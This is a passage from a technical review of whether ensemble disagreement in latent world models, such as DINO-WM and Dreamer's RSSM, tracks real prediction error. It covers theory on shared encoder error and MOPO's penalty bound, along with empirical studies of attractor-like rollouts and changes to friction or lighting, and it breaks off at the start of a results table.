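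The same study provides the best evidence that how accurately a penalty tracks the model's error does not fully determine the agent's return. An automatic search sought the penalty and settings with the highest return on each of 12 datasets. It selected the ensemble's standard deviation or variance nine times and MOPO's predicted noise three times. Standard deviation and variance contain almost the same information, and on Hopper's inflated policies their rank correlations with the error were 0.79 and 0.77. Yet on Hopper the variance never led to a high return, while on HalfCheetah it clearly beat the standard deviation. Squaring the penalty makes large values much larger relative to small ones, and this alone changed how well the agent did.

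The ensemble in this study receives the runners' exact joint positions and speeds, with no images or encoder. The correlation of 0.8 therefore measures how well an ensemble can detect errors in the dynamics when its starting point is correct.

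## What theory says agreement can show when the encoder is shared

When several predictors agree, they may all be close to the right answer or they may all be making the same mistake. Some short algebra separates the two possibilities, but applying it to a world model takes care because the encoder itself produces the "right answer" that the predictors learn to match.

### Spread and shared error

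The algebra comes from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Let $K$ predictors give the values $v_1,\dots,v_K$, with mean $\bar v$, for a quantity whose true value is $y$. Each error $v_k-y$ is the sum of $v_k-\bar v$ and $\bar v-y$. Squaring and averaging over the predictors makes the cross term vanish, because deviations from a mean add up to zero:

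$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(v_k-y)^2=(\bar v-y)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(v_k-\bar v)^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The right side is the squared error of their mean plus the spread of their predictions. Only the spread can be computed without knowing $y$.

For example, three heads predict that the block on Push-T will stop at 48, 50 and 52 pixels. Their spread is 2.7. If the block stops at 50, the average squared error is also 2.7. If it stops at 70, the average squared error is 402.7 and the spread is still 2.7.

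The spread is therefore a lower bound on the average squared error. When it is large, at least some members must be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the converse fails, since a small spread does not imply a small error. (Plan2Explore's formula divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which gives 4 in this example, so with few heads its value can exceed the average squared error.)

Exploration only needs a large spread in the ensemble's predictions to indicate a large error, which it does. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to fit a square wave, and each time added the input with the largest spread out of 800 random candidates to the training data. The networks generalised clearly better than with randomly chosen inputs. Plan2Explore applies the same idea to imagined states. A penalty or a safety check instead treats a small spread as evidence of a small error, which is not guaranteed.

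Krogh and Vedelsby note that the members of a strongly biased ensemble compute very similar functions, and so agree even outside their training data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this by fitting ten networks to a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, so they agreed on the wrong curve on the left and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty there stayed low.

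The networks' predicted noise rose instead, because each network also learned a variance for its prediction, and that variance includes any systematic error the network cannot fit. This may help explain why MOPO's penalty, the largest noise that any member predicts, tracked the true error almost as well as disagreement did in the 2021 tests by Lu and colleagues.

The spread of a standard ensemble captures only some of the variable part of the error. The members train on the same recordings, so their spread reflects different starting weights and data orders, but not how the predictions would change with a different set of recordings. Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 freshly drawn datasets, with ten starting points for each, and found more variation among these networks than within the ensemble. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable, finding that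 an ensemble appears to capture the larger part of the variation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in language models, the captured share grows with model size. Neither result changes the mathematical fact that an error common to all members adds nothing to their spread.

### From latent error to physical error

The heads of a latent world model learn to predict $z^*=\mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})$, the encoding of the next real frame. In the decomposition above, $y$ is therefore $z^*$ and not the block's position, and a second step has to connect the two. Let $\hat z$ be the heads' mean prediction, $s$ the true position and $g$ a decoder or probe. Assume that $g$ has bounded sensitivity, so that its output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the latent state. Going from $g(\hat z)$ to $s$ by way of $g(z^*)$ gives

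$$|g(\hat z)-s|\;\le\;L\,\|\hat z-z^*\|\;+\;|g(z^*)-s|$$

*mLaSDI* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for compressed models of physical simulations, and notes that it is not necessarily tight.

The last term is the decoder's error on the latent state of the true next image. It includes errors caused by what the encoder dropped or encoded incorrectly, as well as the decoder's own errors. The heads' predictions do not appear in this term, so their disagreement carries no information about its size.

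In the simplest case, the latent state is a single number that the decoder takes as the object's position, so $L=1$. Three heads predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The encoder outputs 2.0 for the next frame, but the object is at 5. The spread is 0.007 and the latent error of the mean is zero, yet the physical error is 3. More heads or longer training would bring the predictions closer to 2.0 but leave the physical error at 3.

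Even together, these two results do not guarantee that the spread reflects the physical error. A small spread does not bound the latent error, so it does not bound the physical error either. A large spread implies a large average latent error, but the physical error may still be small, because the heads' predictions may differ in something that does not affect the decoder's output, such as the shade of the table.

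Computing the spread in pixels, after decoding each head's prediction, partly fixes this. The decomposition then applies with the true position as $y$, so the decoded spread is a lower bound on the members' average squared physical error. It still leaves out the error the members share. In the example with the object at 5, the decoded spread is still 0.007.

The sensitivity limit must also hold at the predicted latent states. *mLaSDI* assumes it on a set that contains both the true and the predicted latent states. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) must first prove that its latent states stay in the region where its decoder is accurate. A probe fitted to encodings of real frames has no such proof for latent states late in an imagined rollout.

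Errors accumulate over a rollout in a similar way. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) considers dynamics whose one-step error is at most $\epsilon$ and which multiply the distance between two latent states by at most $\ell$ at each step. After $k$ steps, the latent error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+\ell+\dots+\ell^{\,k-1})$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and 15 steps, the limit is 0.48 for $\ell=0.8$, 1.5 for $\ell=1$ and 7.2 for $\ell=1.2$.

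This sum starts from a correct latent state. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) adds the encoder's error on the first frame, which the rollout can multiply by $\ell^{\,k}$, or about 15 in the last case. The encoder's error on the goal image also affects planners such as DINO-WM's. All the heads start from the same wrong latent state, so they share the error it causes, and their disagreement doesn't measure it. Vakalis, who derives a similar sum, therefore tests the encoder before the dynamics.

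### Two situations with one latent state

An encoder that drops information creates a harder limit. Suppose it keeps the block's position but drops its angle. Two frames with the block in the same place at different angles then produce the same latent state $z$, but the same push moves the block to 40 pixels in the first case and to 60 in the second.

Every head receives the same $z$ and the same action in both cases, so each head makes the same prediction in both. That prediction must be wrong by at least 10 pixels in one of them. If both cases are equally common in the recordings, training with squared error moves every head's prediction towards 50. The spread between heads then approaches zero while the error stays at 10 pixels.

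With limited data, heads trained on separate samples would differ slightly, because one sample contains a few more pushes of the first kind and another a few more of the second. If each head learns from $n$ such pushes, their predictions have a standard deviation of about $10/\sqrt{n}$ pixels, which is 1 pixel for 100 pushes and 0.1 for 10,000. More data reduces the disagreement but not the error, so the model looks more reliable.

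More diverse heads cannot separate the two situations. A different architecture or starting point gives a different function, but any function gives the same output for the same input. Any statistic computed from the heads' outputs therefore has the same value in both situations.

The argument holds exactly only when the heads' entire input is the same. In an RSSM, that input includes the memory, so an earlier frame that revealed the angle may still help. The limit weakens gradually as two latent states move apart. If a head's prediction changes by at most 100 pixels per latent unit, its answers for latent states that differ by 0.01 can be at most 1 pixel apart, although the right answers here are 20 pixels apart.

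Merged latent states also undermine the rollout bound. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* compares the learned dynamics with a true transition function in the same latent space. No such function exists here, because it would have to map $z$ and the same push to both 40 and 60.

Some merging of frames is desirable. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) requires its encoder to ignore nuisance variation, such as a change of lighting, but still distinguish states that differ in task-relevant ways. Merging two frames does no harm if every action leads to the same relevant outcomes from both.

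Predicted noise could also mark $z$ as unreliable. A head that predicts a distribution can learn that the outcomes scatter by about 10 pixels around 50, so it would correctly predict large noise. This works only if the recordings include both situations. If a hazard never occurred in training and the encoder gives it the latent state of a harmless scene, the head will predict a narrow distribution because it learned from harmless scenes alone.

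Khan and Šiljak make a related argument about information that the encoder passes on but all the predictors ignore. They expect that more varied starting weights would not help there either. This argument is weaker than the one from merged states because it depends on what training teaches, and they think that training on several levels of friction would very likely fix the case they studied. But once the encoder has dropped a variable, no training of the heads can restore it from that latent state.

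The proof assumes a shared encoder, so it doesn't apply when each member has its own. The members can then disagree about the angle, but they may still agree, because encoders trained on the same images with the same loss may all drop it.

### Why latent disagreement has no physical unit

If a designer multiplies every latent state by 10 and adjusts the networks to match, the world model makes the same predictions about the world. The three heads that predicted 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 now predict 19, 20 and 21. Their variance rises from 0.007 to 0.67, so an alarm set at 0.1 goes off only in the rescaled model. The physical bound does not change, because the decoder's sensitivity $L$ falls by the same factor of 10 as the latent error rises.

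Uniform scaling at least preserves the order of the predictions. Stretching one coordinate can reverse it. The latent state in this example has two coordinates, one for the block's position and one for the table's shade:

| | Variance in position | Variance in shade | Total | Total after tripling the shade coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First push | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second push | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

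Before the change, the first push has the greater disagreement. Afterwards the second does, although nothing about either push has changed.

LeWorldModel's Gaussian loss term limits the overall scale of its latent states, but it doesn't determine how many pixels one latent unit corresponds to or how much of the latent space describes the table's shade. A frozen encoder's scale comes from pretraining, where the block's position had no special importance.

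Some measures of disagreement, such as LOMPO's variance of log-likelihoods and the Jensen–Rényi divergence, do not depend on the scale. Linear rescaling shifts the log-density that each member gives to a state by the same constant, so the variance stays the same. Both measures compare the members' differences with the noise that the members predict, so the scale cancels. But scale independence does not make a measure accurate, since LOMPO's penalty tracked the true error worst in the comparison by Lu and colleagues.

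*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces distances in raw coordinates with a metric that the learned model induces. This gives a reason for the distances' scale, but the metric can inherit the model's errors. Converting disagreement into pixels still requires measurements of real positions.

### The bound behind reward penalties

The theorem behind uncertainty penalties comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the discounted total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in reality, $\hat\eta(\pi)$ for the total it earns in the model, and $V^\pi(s')$ for the real value of arriving in state $s'$. With $T$ for the real dynamics and $\hat T$ for the learned ones,

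$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\,\bar{\mathbb E}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T}V^\pi(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim T}V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

where $\bar{\mathbb E}$ is a discounted sum over the steps of the imagined rollouts. The model overstates the return to the extent that its next states are better than the real ones.

Nobody knows $V^\pi$, but if every reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The bracket is then at most that number times the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Now let $u(s,a)$ be an uncertainty estimate that is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. It follows that

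$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\bar{\mathbb E}\big[r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)\big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. A policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises it also satisfies

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big\{\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\bar{\mathbb E}_\pi[u]\big\}$$

so it does nearly as well as the best policy whose imagined rollouts stay where $u$ is small.

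The penalised return is a lower bound on the real return only if $u$ is large enough. If a policy earns 100 in the model and 40 in reality, a valid $u$ produces a total penalty of at least 60, so the penalised return is at most 40. If $u$ is too small and the penalties add up to only 6, the penalised return is 94, which is higher than the real return.

The theorem requires an upper bound on the model's error, but the spread among the heads is a lower bound on their squared error. A larger $\lambda$ helps if the error never exceeds some fixed multiple of the spread. No $\lambda$ is large enough where the heads agree exactly and are wrong. Jiménez and colleagues recommend that safety-critical applications treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and assess bias separately.

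Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator they use in practice "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they set $\lambda$ by hand. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, the theoretical value of $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the probabilities would subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step, almost the maximum reward.

This version of the theorem is useless for a world model that predicts a single point, such as DINO-WM, because the total variation distance between two points is 1 unless they coincide. A second version uses the distance between the predicted and the real next state, multiplied by a limit on how fast the value changes from state to state. Yu and colleagues say this limit is generally impossible to verify in their setting.

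Rafailov and colleagues extend the theorem to latent space by assuming that the latent states form a Markov decision process, in which the latent state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next latent state and the reward. The encoder may then merge two situations only if those probabilities are the same in both for every action. For the result to hold in the real world, the reward decoder must also be right, and the encoder must give a situation the same latent state in deployment as in training, even if, for example, someone dims the lamp. *Vision-Predictor-Action* points out that an image encoder with standard attention has no global limit on how far a small change in the image can move the latent state, unless designers build one in. Finally, $u$ must be at least as large as the true error of the latent dynamics, which LOMPO's heuristic penalty does not ensure.

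The first condition is necessary even with unlimited data. Suppose the encoder drops the block's angle, and a final push into the goal earns a reward of 1 if the block is aligned and 0 otherwise. In the recordings, the operator approached from the left and the block was aligned 90% of the time. The model correctly learns an average reward of 0.9 for this latent state and push, and all the heads agree. A new policy approaches from the right, which always leaves the block misaligned. Its real reward is 0, but the model predicts 0.9 with no penalty. The guarantee fails because the latent state isn't Markov.

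### Which fault raises which signal

Surprise and feature distance could each make up for some of what disagreement misses, though both depend on the encoder. Feature distance measures how far a latent state lies from those of the training frames.

The table below gives an example from a one-dimensional world. In training, the object's position lay between 0 and 10, and an ordinary push moved it by 1. The decoder takes the latent state as the position. Disagreement is the variance of three heads' predictions, and surprise is the gap between their mean and the encoder's second output. Feature distance is how far the encoder's first output lies outside the range from 0 to 10. The dynamics count as right if they would predict correctly from a correct latent state.

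| Case | Encoder | Dynamics | Object | Encoder's outputs | Heads' predictions | Disagreement | Surprise | Feature distance | Physical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary push | right | right | 4 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare hard push | right | wrong | 4 → 8 | 4 → 8 | 5, 7, 9 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slippery floor | right | wrong | 4 → 7 | 4 → 7 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.007 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
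| Glare in the second frame | wrong | right | 4 → 5 | 4 → 7 | 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.007 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant shift | wrong | right | 4 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Strange lighting | wrong | right on average | 4 → 5 | 30 → 31 | 25, 31, 37 | 24 | 0 | 20 | 26 |
| Shadow on a slippery floor | wrong | wrong | 4 → 7 | 1 → 2 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The slippery floor and the glare produce identical encoder outputs, and surprise is 2 in both cases. The prediction is wrong on the slippery floor, but with the glare it is right and the encoder has misread the frame used to check it. Surprise alone therefore cannot show whether the error is in the prediction or the encoding. Later frames may help, since glare can pass while the floor stays slippery. A lasting misreading would be harder to distinguish from a lasting change in the physics.

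With the constant shift, all three signals are as low as for an ordinary push, although the object is 3 units from its predicted position. In the last case, the dynamics fail to predict the slide and the encoder misses it too, so surprise is zero.

Information that the encoder drops has the same effect. If the latent state omits the block's angle, the block can turn 40 degrees further than it should without causing any surprise, because the angle is in neither the prediction nor the encoded frame. Surprise may rise some steps later, when the unexpected angle sends the block to an unexpected place, but by then the robot has already acted.

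Feature distance works best when an unfamiliar scene produces an unfamiliar latent state, as under the strange lighting. It gives no warning if the encoder maps the scene to a familiar latent state. Predicted latent states add another risk, because a wrong prediction can also look familiar. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give the example of a world model trained without any data of a car entering a certain failure region. When the car drove into that region in an imagined rollout, the model predicted that it was in a safe place outside. The predicted latent state looked ordinary, so Seo and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the transition instead. Their ensemble is trained on latent states from a single pretrained encoder, so the limits of shared encoders apply to it too.

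Some entries in the table are more certain than others. On the slippery floor, disagreement must be low because the heads receive the same latent state and action as in an ordinary push. With several frames as input, this holds only until the change affects one of them. For the constant shift, zero surprise follows from the encoder's outputs. The squared-error decomposition, the decoder bound, the argument from merged states and the effects of rescaling are mathematical results under their stated conditions. MOPO's bound is also a theorem, but using disagreement as the penalty is a heuristic, since nobody has shown that the disagreement is large enough for the bound to hold.

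The expectation of high disagreement for the hard push and the strange lighting is also heuristic. In practice, separately trained networks often extrapolate differently where data are thin, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

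## Dreamer's imagined rollouts checked against the simulator

Whether a trained ensemble will disagree when an imagined rollout goes wrong is an empirical question. Berger and colleagues tested this on the RSSM, Dreamer's world model, in work for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference. They gave the same actions to the model and the simulator and compared where each placed the body. Over 50 steps the positions drifted apart, while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low or fell.

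### The setup

The study uses four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: cartpole swing-up, cheetah run, hopper hop and walker run. For each task, the team trained two versions of the RSSM five times each, with a million environment steps per run. The random part of the latent state is Gaussian in one version and made up of 32 discrete variables with 32 possible values each in the other, as in DreamerV2.

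Each world model is paired with five heads, each of which predicts a distribution over the next latent state. Disagreement is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the five distributions. Training the heads doesn't change the world model.

The team trained a decoder of body positions jointly with the RSSM so that they could compare latent states with the simulator. The decoder outputs joint angles and other positions, but not how far the body has travelled. Dreamer's scores were about the same with and without the decoder.

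In the main test, Berger and colleagues ran an imagined rollout in which the policy picked actions from the imagined latent states, then replayed those actions in the simulator. As a control, they made one-step predictions from latent states just updated with a real image.

They also compared familiar starting points with unfamiliar ones. In each training run, they took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar, and ran ten rollouts from each state. Over five runs, this gives 500 rollouts per task for each kind of start.

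### Three findings

Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto the two directions in which they vary most and drew arrows showing the average movement in one step. An imagined rollout from an unfamiliar start soon joined the main stream of arrows. They call this an attractor because the dynamics pull the rollout towards latent regions that the training data support well, even if the body in the simulator is doing something else. They saw similar patterns in all four tasks and both versions of the RSSM.

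Disagreement didn't follow the position error, which grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low and steady from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high and quickly fell to the same low level. In the control, real images kept the position error small from familiar starts and reduced it from unfamiliar ones.

The third finding is that imagined rollouts systematically overestimated rewards. The team tested this from 1,000 random starts per training run, without selecting them by disagreement. Predicted rewards were accurate when real images kept updating the predictions. Berger and colleagues suggest that the well-supported regions coincide with successful behaviour. If so, a walker that is about to fall can recover its stride in an imagined rollout and keep collecting reward.

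### Why a check at each step misses the error

The disagreement at step $t$, $u_t=D(\hat z_t,a_t)$, depends on the imagined latent state and the action but not on the real state. The heads' predictions can therefore agree even when the real body isn't in the imagined situation, as with the imagined block on the wrong side of the table.

In this invented example, a walker leans 40 degrees and is about to fall. Each head predicts the next lean from the current imagined lean, and the rollout continues from the world model's own prediction.

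| Step | Imagined lean before | Heads' predictions | Disagreement (variance) | Imagined lean after | Real lean after | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40° | 25°, 35°, 45° | 67 | 30° | 50° | 20° |
| 2 | 30° | 12°, 15°, 18° | 6 | 15° | 65° | 50° |
| 3 | 15° | 4°, 5°, 6° | 0.7 | 5° | 90° | 85° |

At step 3, the heads are right that a walker leaning 15 degrees would straighten up. The real walker is on the floor.

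Adding up the disagreement along the rollout would preserve the early warning, because the total goes from 67 to 73 and can't fall. It would help less from familiar starts, where the total would rise at a steady rate whether or not the rollout was accurate. Berger and colleagues did not test a running total. Their flat disagreement from familiar starts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that makes the same small error at every step would also show constant disagreement while its total error grew. The fall in disagreement from unfamiliar starts is harder to explain by a constant error.

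### Models that predict measured body states

Researchers borrowed ensemble disagreement from models that receive joint angles and speeds directly from sensors or a simulator. A common design is the probabilistic ensemble, a set of networks that each predict a Gaussian distribution over the next body state. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) uses such an ensemble in a method called Infoprop. Frauenknecht is also joint first author of the Berger study.

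Infoprop combines the members' predictions into one estimate and measures how much information about the real next state the model's errors have destroyed. With $H_k$ for that loss at step $k$, a rollout continues only while

$$H_t\le\lambda_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k\le t}H_k\le\lambda_2$$

The first limit stops a rollout when it enters an unfamiliar region, and the second stops it when many small errors have added up. The method assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the first limit holds, so it doesn't cover errors that all ensemble members share.

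This works well enough to train real machines. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) describes a one-wheeled robot that learned to race from 11 minutes of its own driving and clearly beat a conventional predictive controller.

For contrast, Berger and colleagues ran Infoprop's ensemble on HalfCheetah, a task similar to their own cheetah task. A rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, and the ensemble members disagreed strongly. Lu and colleagues had already plotted a model rollout of the simulated Hopper in which the ensemble's variance followed the true error more closely than the other penalties. In such a model, an error tends to produce a body state unlike any in the recordings, and the members extrapolate differently from that state.

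But ensemble disagreement can also be misleading in a model without an image encoder. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, and tested the ensemble that a follow-up project added to it. The model takes in 45 measured quantities 50 times a second. In rollouts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, and disagreement ranked the errors better than the number of steps did.

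However, the disagreement was much smaller than the error. If they matched, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% did at 100 steps. Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 to match the error at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single correction factor works for both.

Part of the cause is that the software gives all five ensemble members the average of their predictions after each step, so the spread at step 100 still reflects one step of disagreement. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, 33% of errors fell within one standard deviation. The members also share a recurrent network and differ only in their small output heads. Singh's data come from one robot walking with one gait, and the released model may have been trained on the same recordings.

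The heads in the Berger study also all follow a single imagined rollout. Berger and colleagues did not try giving each head its own rollout, which might therefore increase the heads' spread, though the attractor could also draw all of them to the same familiar region.

Something other than images may explain the difference between the two cheetahs. The RSSM's memory is a gated recurrent unit, which keeps every value between −1 and 1, so its rollouts can't grow without bound as predicted joint speeds can. In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3's RSSM on complete physical states without images and compared it with MoSim, which predicts how positions and speeds change. MoSim was far more accurate on simple physics. For circular motion, its mean squared error was 0.0012, against 0.823 for the RSSM. Over longer rollouts, however, MoSim's error grew exponentially, while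 the RSSM's grew less.

Li and colleagues suggest that the slower-growing models gradually lose information about the particular trajectory and rely instead on the general dynamics they have learned. This resembles the attractor, and it happened without an image encoder. They did not measure disagreement, so the decisive comparison is still missing. It would require training an RSSM on measured states with the same heads that Berger and colleagues used.

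### How well the evidence supports the attractor

The evidence for the attractor itself is mostly visual. A two-dimensional projection can make distant latent states look close, and Berger and colleagues drew projections only for the best training run of each task. They call these results observations, not definitive findings. They also infer from low disagreement that a region is well supported, without measuring how close it lies to the training states.

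*Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) measures the distance between the distribution of DreamerV3's imagined latent states and its training states on the Atari game Boxing. The distance grew over the first five steps and then levelled off. This is consistent with rollouts that settle somewhere, but not with rollouts that return to the training data. The starting states were not selected for being unfamiliar, so the result doesn't rule out that rollouts starting further from the training data would return to it.

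Another problem is that Berger and colleagues chose their ten starting states, out of roughly 100,000, for their extreme disagreement. Extreme values usually move back towards the average, so disagreement would fall somewhat even without an attractor. Many of the candidates also came from imagined rollouts that had already run for some time, so a latent state may be odd because of earlier prediction errors while the simulated body is in an ordinary pose. Placing the simulated body in poses that the recordings lack would be a cleaner test, since it doesn't use disagreement to choose the starts. These problems don't explain why the position error grows, so low disagreement late in a rollout is still poor evidence that the rollout is accurate.

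Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the position decoder has limited accuracy. But it was accurate when real images updated the latent state from a familiar start, so a generally bad decoder can't explain the growing error. The decoder could still be worse on imagined states, but this is less likely because the decoded images and positions mostly agreed in the examples the team inspected.

Position error can also exaggerate how wrong a rollout is. If an imagined cheetah runs 5% too fast, it will be half a stride ahead of the simulated one after ten strides, with its legs in the opposite position. This may not matter if the planner only has to predict whether the cheetah keeps running.

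The replay method raises a larger doubt about the rewards, because the policy reacts to the imagined body and the simulator then repeats those actions regardless of what the simulated body does. Suppose random sampling in the model tilts an imagined walker to one side, and the policy takes a step to catch it. The simulated walker never tilted, so the same step can make it stumble and earn less than the imagined reward, even if the model is right on average. The control with real images doesn't rule this out, because there the policy reacted to the body that was actually moving. Testing whether imagination inflates a policy's value would require letting the policy respond to the simulator's camera images as it acts.

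*Dream-MPC* (2026) presents a planner that improves its actions by gradient steps through a latent model. It compares predicted returns with the returns that a trained policy achieved on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and reports only small differences. The differences are probably small because the planner predicts only a few steps ahead and replans at every step. Dreamer's imagined rollouts are also short, at 15 or 16 steps compared with 50 in the Berger study.

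The errors can also be pessimistic. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) reports that a driving model's reward error grew with rollout depth, but the model predicted too many extreme penalties, such as those for collisions. If rollouts drift towards what the recordings contain, the bias could depend on whether they show mostly success or many crashes. That would fit both results, but neither study tests it.

The average curves in the Berger study show that disagreement does not grow with the error over time. They don't show whether, among rollouts of the same length, those with higher disagreement are less accurate, which a planner needs to know to choose between them. The filter that Liu and colleagues added to DreamerV3 makes this kind of comparison. In their experiments, unlike in the Berger study, disagreement grew with depth, perhaps because their heads predict the next image embedding rather than the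 latent state.

Results from other kinds of world model are also mixed. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement kept growing over 50 steps in a frozen-feature model. Vakalis audited similar models and found movement towards the training data, but did not establish the full attractor pattern.

### Where the attractor might come from

Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from built-in biases of latent dynamics models based on variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a random latent state and learn to redraw it. The RSSM belongs to this family. They offer this as a hypothesis, have no experiment for it and don't single out one feature of these models. The training objective is one candidate, since earlier work shows that it distorts the RSSM's uncertainty. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based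 Reinforcement Learning*, trace the distortion to the way the RSSM treats its past estimates. Leaving out the actions, the term that trains its dynamics is

$$\mathbb E_{q(z_{t-1}\mid o_{\le t-1})}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t\mid z_{t-1},o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid z_{t-1})\big)$$

The average is over estimates of $z_{t-1}$ that use images only up to step $t-1$. If the next image shows that an estimate was wrong, the RSSM can't revise it, so the dynamics model has to account for the jump from that estimate to the next one.

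Becker and Neumann illustrate this with a person who says a box contains a hamster. When the box opens, a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person was wrong, but a learner that can't revise its first belief has to conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats, so it overestimates how random the world is.

The same effect appeared in a small linear system with known noise. Smoothing, which lets later observations revise earlier estimates, recovered the correct noise variance of 0.01, while the RSSM objective gave a much larger value. The transition matrix learned with smoothing was also about ten times closer to the true one.

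The excess noise seems to help Dreamer. It keeps the dynamics from becoming overconfident, and Becker and Neumann think this is why the RSSM does well without estimating epistemic uncertainty. When they added smoothing to the RSSM, its returns fell. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates epistemic uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, but on average it didn't change the returns of either the original or the smoothed RSSM.

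The Variational Recurrent Kalman Network, an alternative to the RSSM, uses a simpler latent model that allows exact smoothing and adds dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It matched the RSSM on standard tasks and beat it when objects hid part of the view or when only one in every four to eight images arrived. Without dropout it did worse than the RSSM on the standard tasks, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty affected returns in this design.

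This suggests one way the objective could produce an attractor, though neither team tested it. During training, the dynamics learn to jump from a mistaken latent state to one that fits a real image. In an imagined rollout, they may make the same kind of jump with no image to justify it, and land in a familiar state unrelated to the body's real state.

Berger and colleagues also pass their "transition matrix output" through a sigmoid-based function taken from Becker and Neumann, who use one in the Kalman network to keep its latent dynamics stable and slightly damped. If the function has the same effect in the RSSM, it would pull rollouts inward regardless of the training objective.

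The possible remedies Berger and colleagues list include restructuring the latent space, parametrising it differently, and better variational inference of the kind Becker and Neumann propose. Becker and Neumann judged their agents mainly by the rewards they earned, so repeating the simulator comparison on the Kalman network would directly test whether that network removes the attractor.

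## Changing the physics or the lighting under a trained model

Berger and colleagues let the model's rollouts drift from a simulator whose physics stayed the same. Khan and Šiljak changed the simulator mid-run by making the floor slippery, altering the friction, shoving the block or changing the lighting. They measured whether ensemble disagreement rose with the model's error. On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter.

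### The experiment

The world model is DINO-WM, which Zhou and colleagues built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and the task is Push-T. The encoder turns each frame into 256 patch vectors of 384 numbers each. The predictor receives the patch vectors for the last three frames, the actions, and four numbers for the pusher's position and velocity. It isn't given the block's position or velocity, so it has to infer them from the patch vectors.

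Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors, each on 4,000 recorded episodes, and measured disagreement as the spread of their predictions. They measured surprise in latent space. To measure physical error, they used a probe that reads the block's position from the predicted latent state, and they expressed the error in pixels of the 512-pixel frame.

Khan and Šiljak ran 200 pairs of rollouts for each change. The two rollouts in a pair start from the same state and use the same actions, but only one contains the change. Each result is the ratio of the changed rollout's value to the unchanged one's, so a disagreement of 2 means that the change doubled the disagreement. They average the ratios geometrically, so that a doubling in one pair and a halving in another cancel out.

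They also found that the original Push-T code sets friction on the wrong kind of object in the physics engine. As a result, the predictors were trained only on frictionless contact between pusher and block.

### Why the model needs real frames

In an imagined rollout, which Khan and Šiljak call open loop, the disagreement at step $t$ depends only on the first frame and the actions:

$$u_t=D(o_0,\;a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

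If the floor turns slippery at step 20, the first frame and the actions stay the same, so the ensemble's disagreement is the same as it would have been on a dry floor. This holds for an ensemble of any size or quality.

For the tests of a changed world, Khan and Šiljak used a second mode, monitoring, in which the predictors look one step ahead from the last three real frames:

$$u_t=D(o_{t-2},o_{t-1},o_t,\;a_{t-2},a_{t-1},a_t)$$

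(Both formulas omit the pusher's position and velocity.) A slide can now affect the disagreement, because the block is in a different place in each of the three frames.

Monitoring gives disagreement a better chance than it has in planning, where the robot compares candidate actions by imagined rollouts.

### Error up, disagreement down

| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
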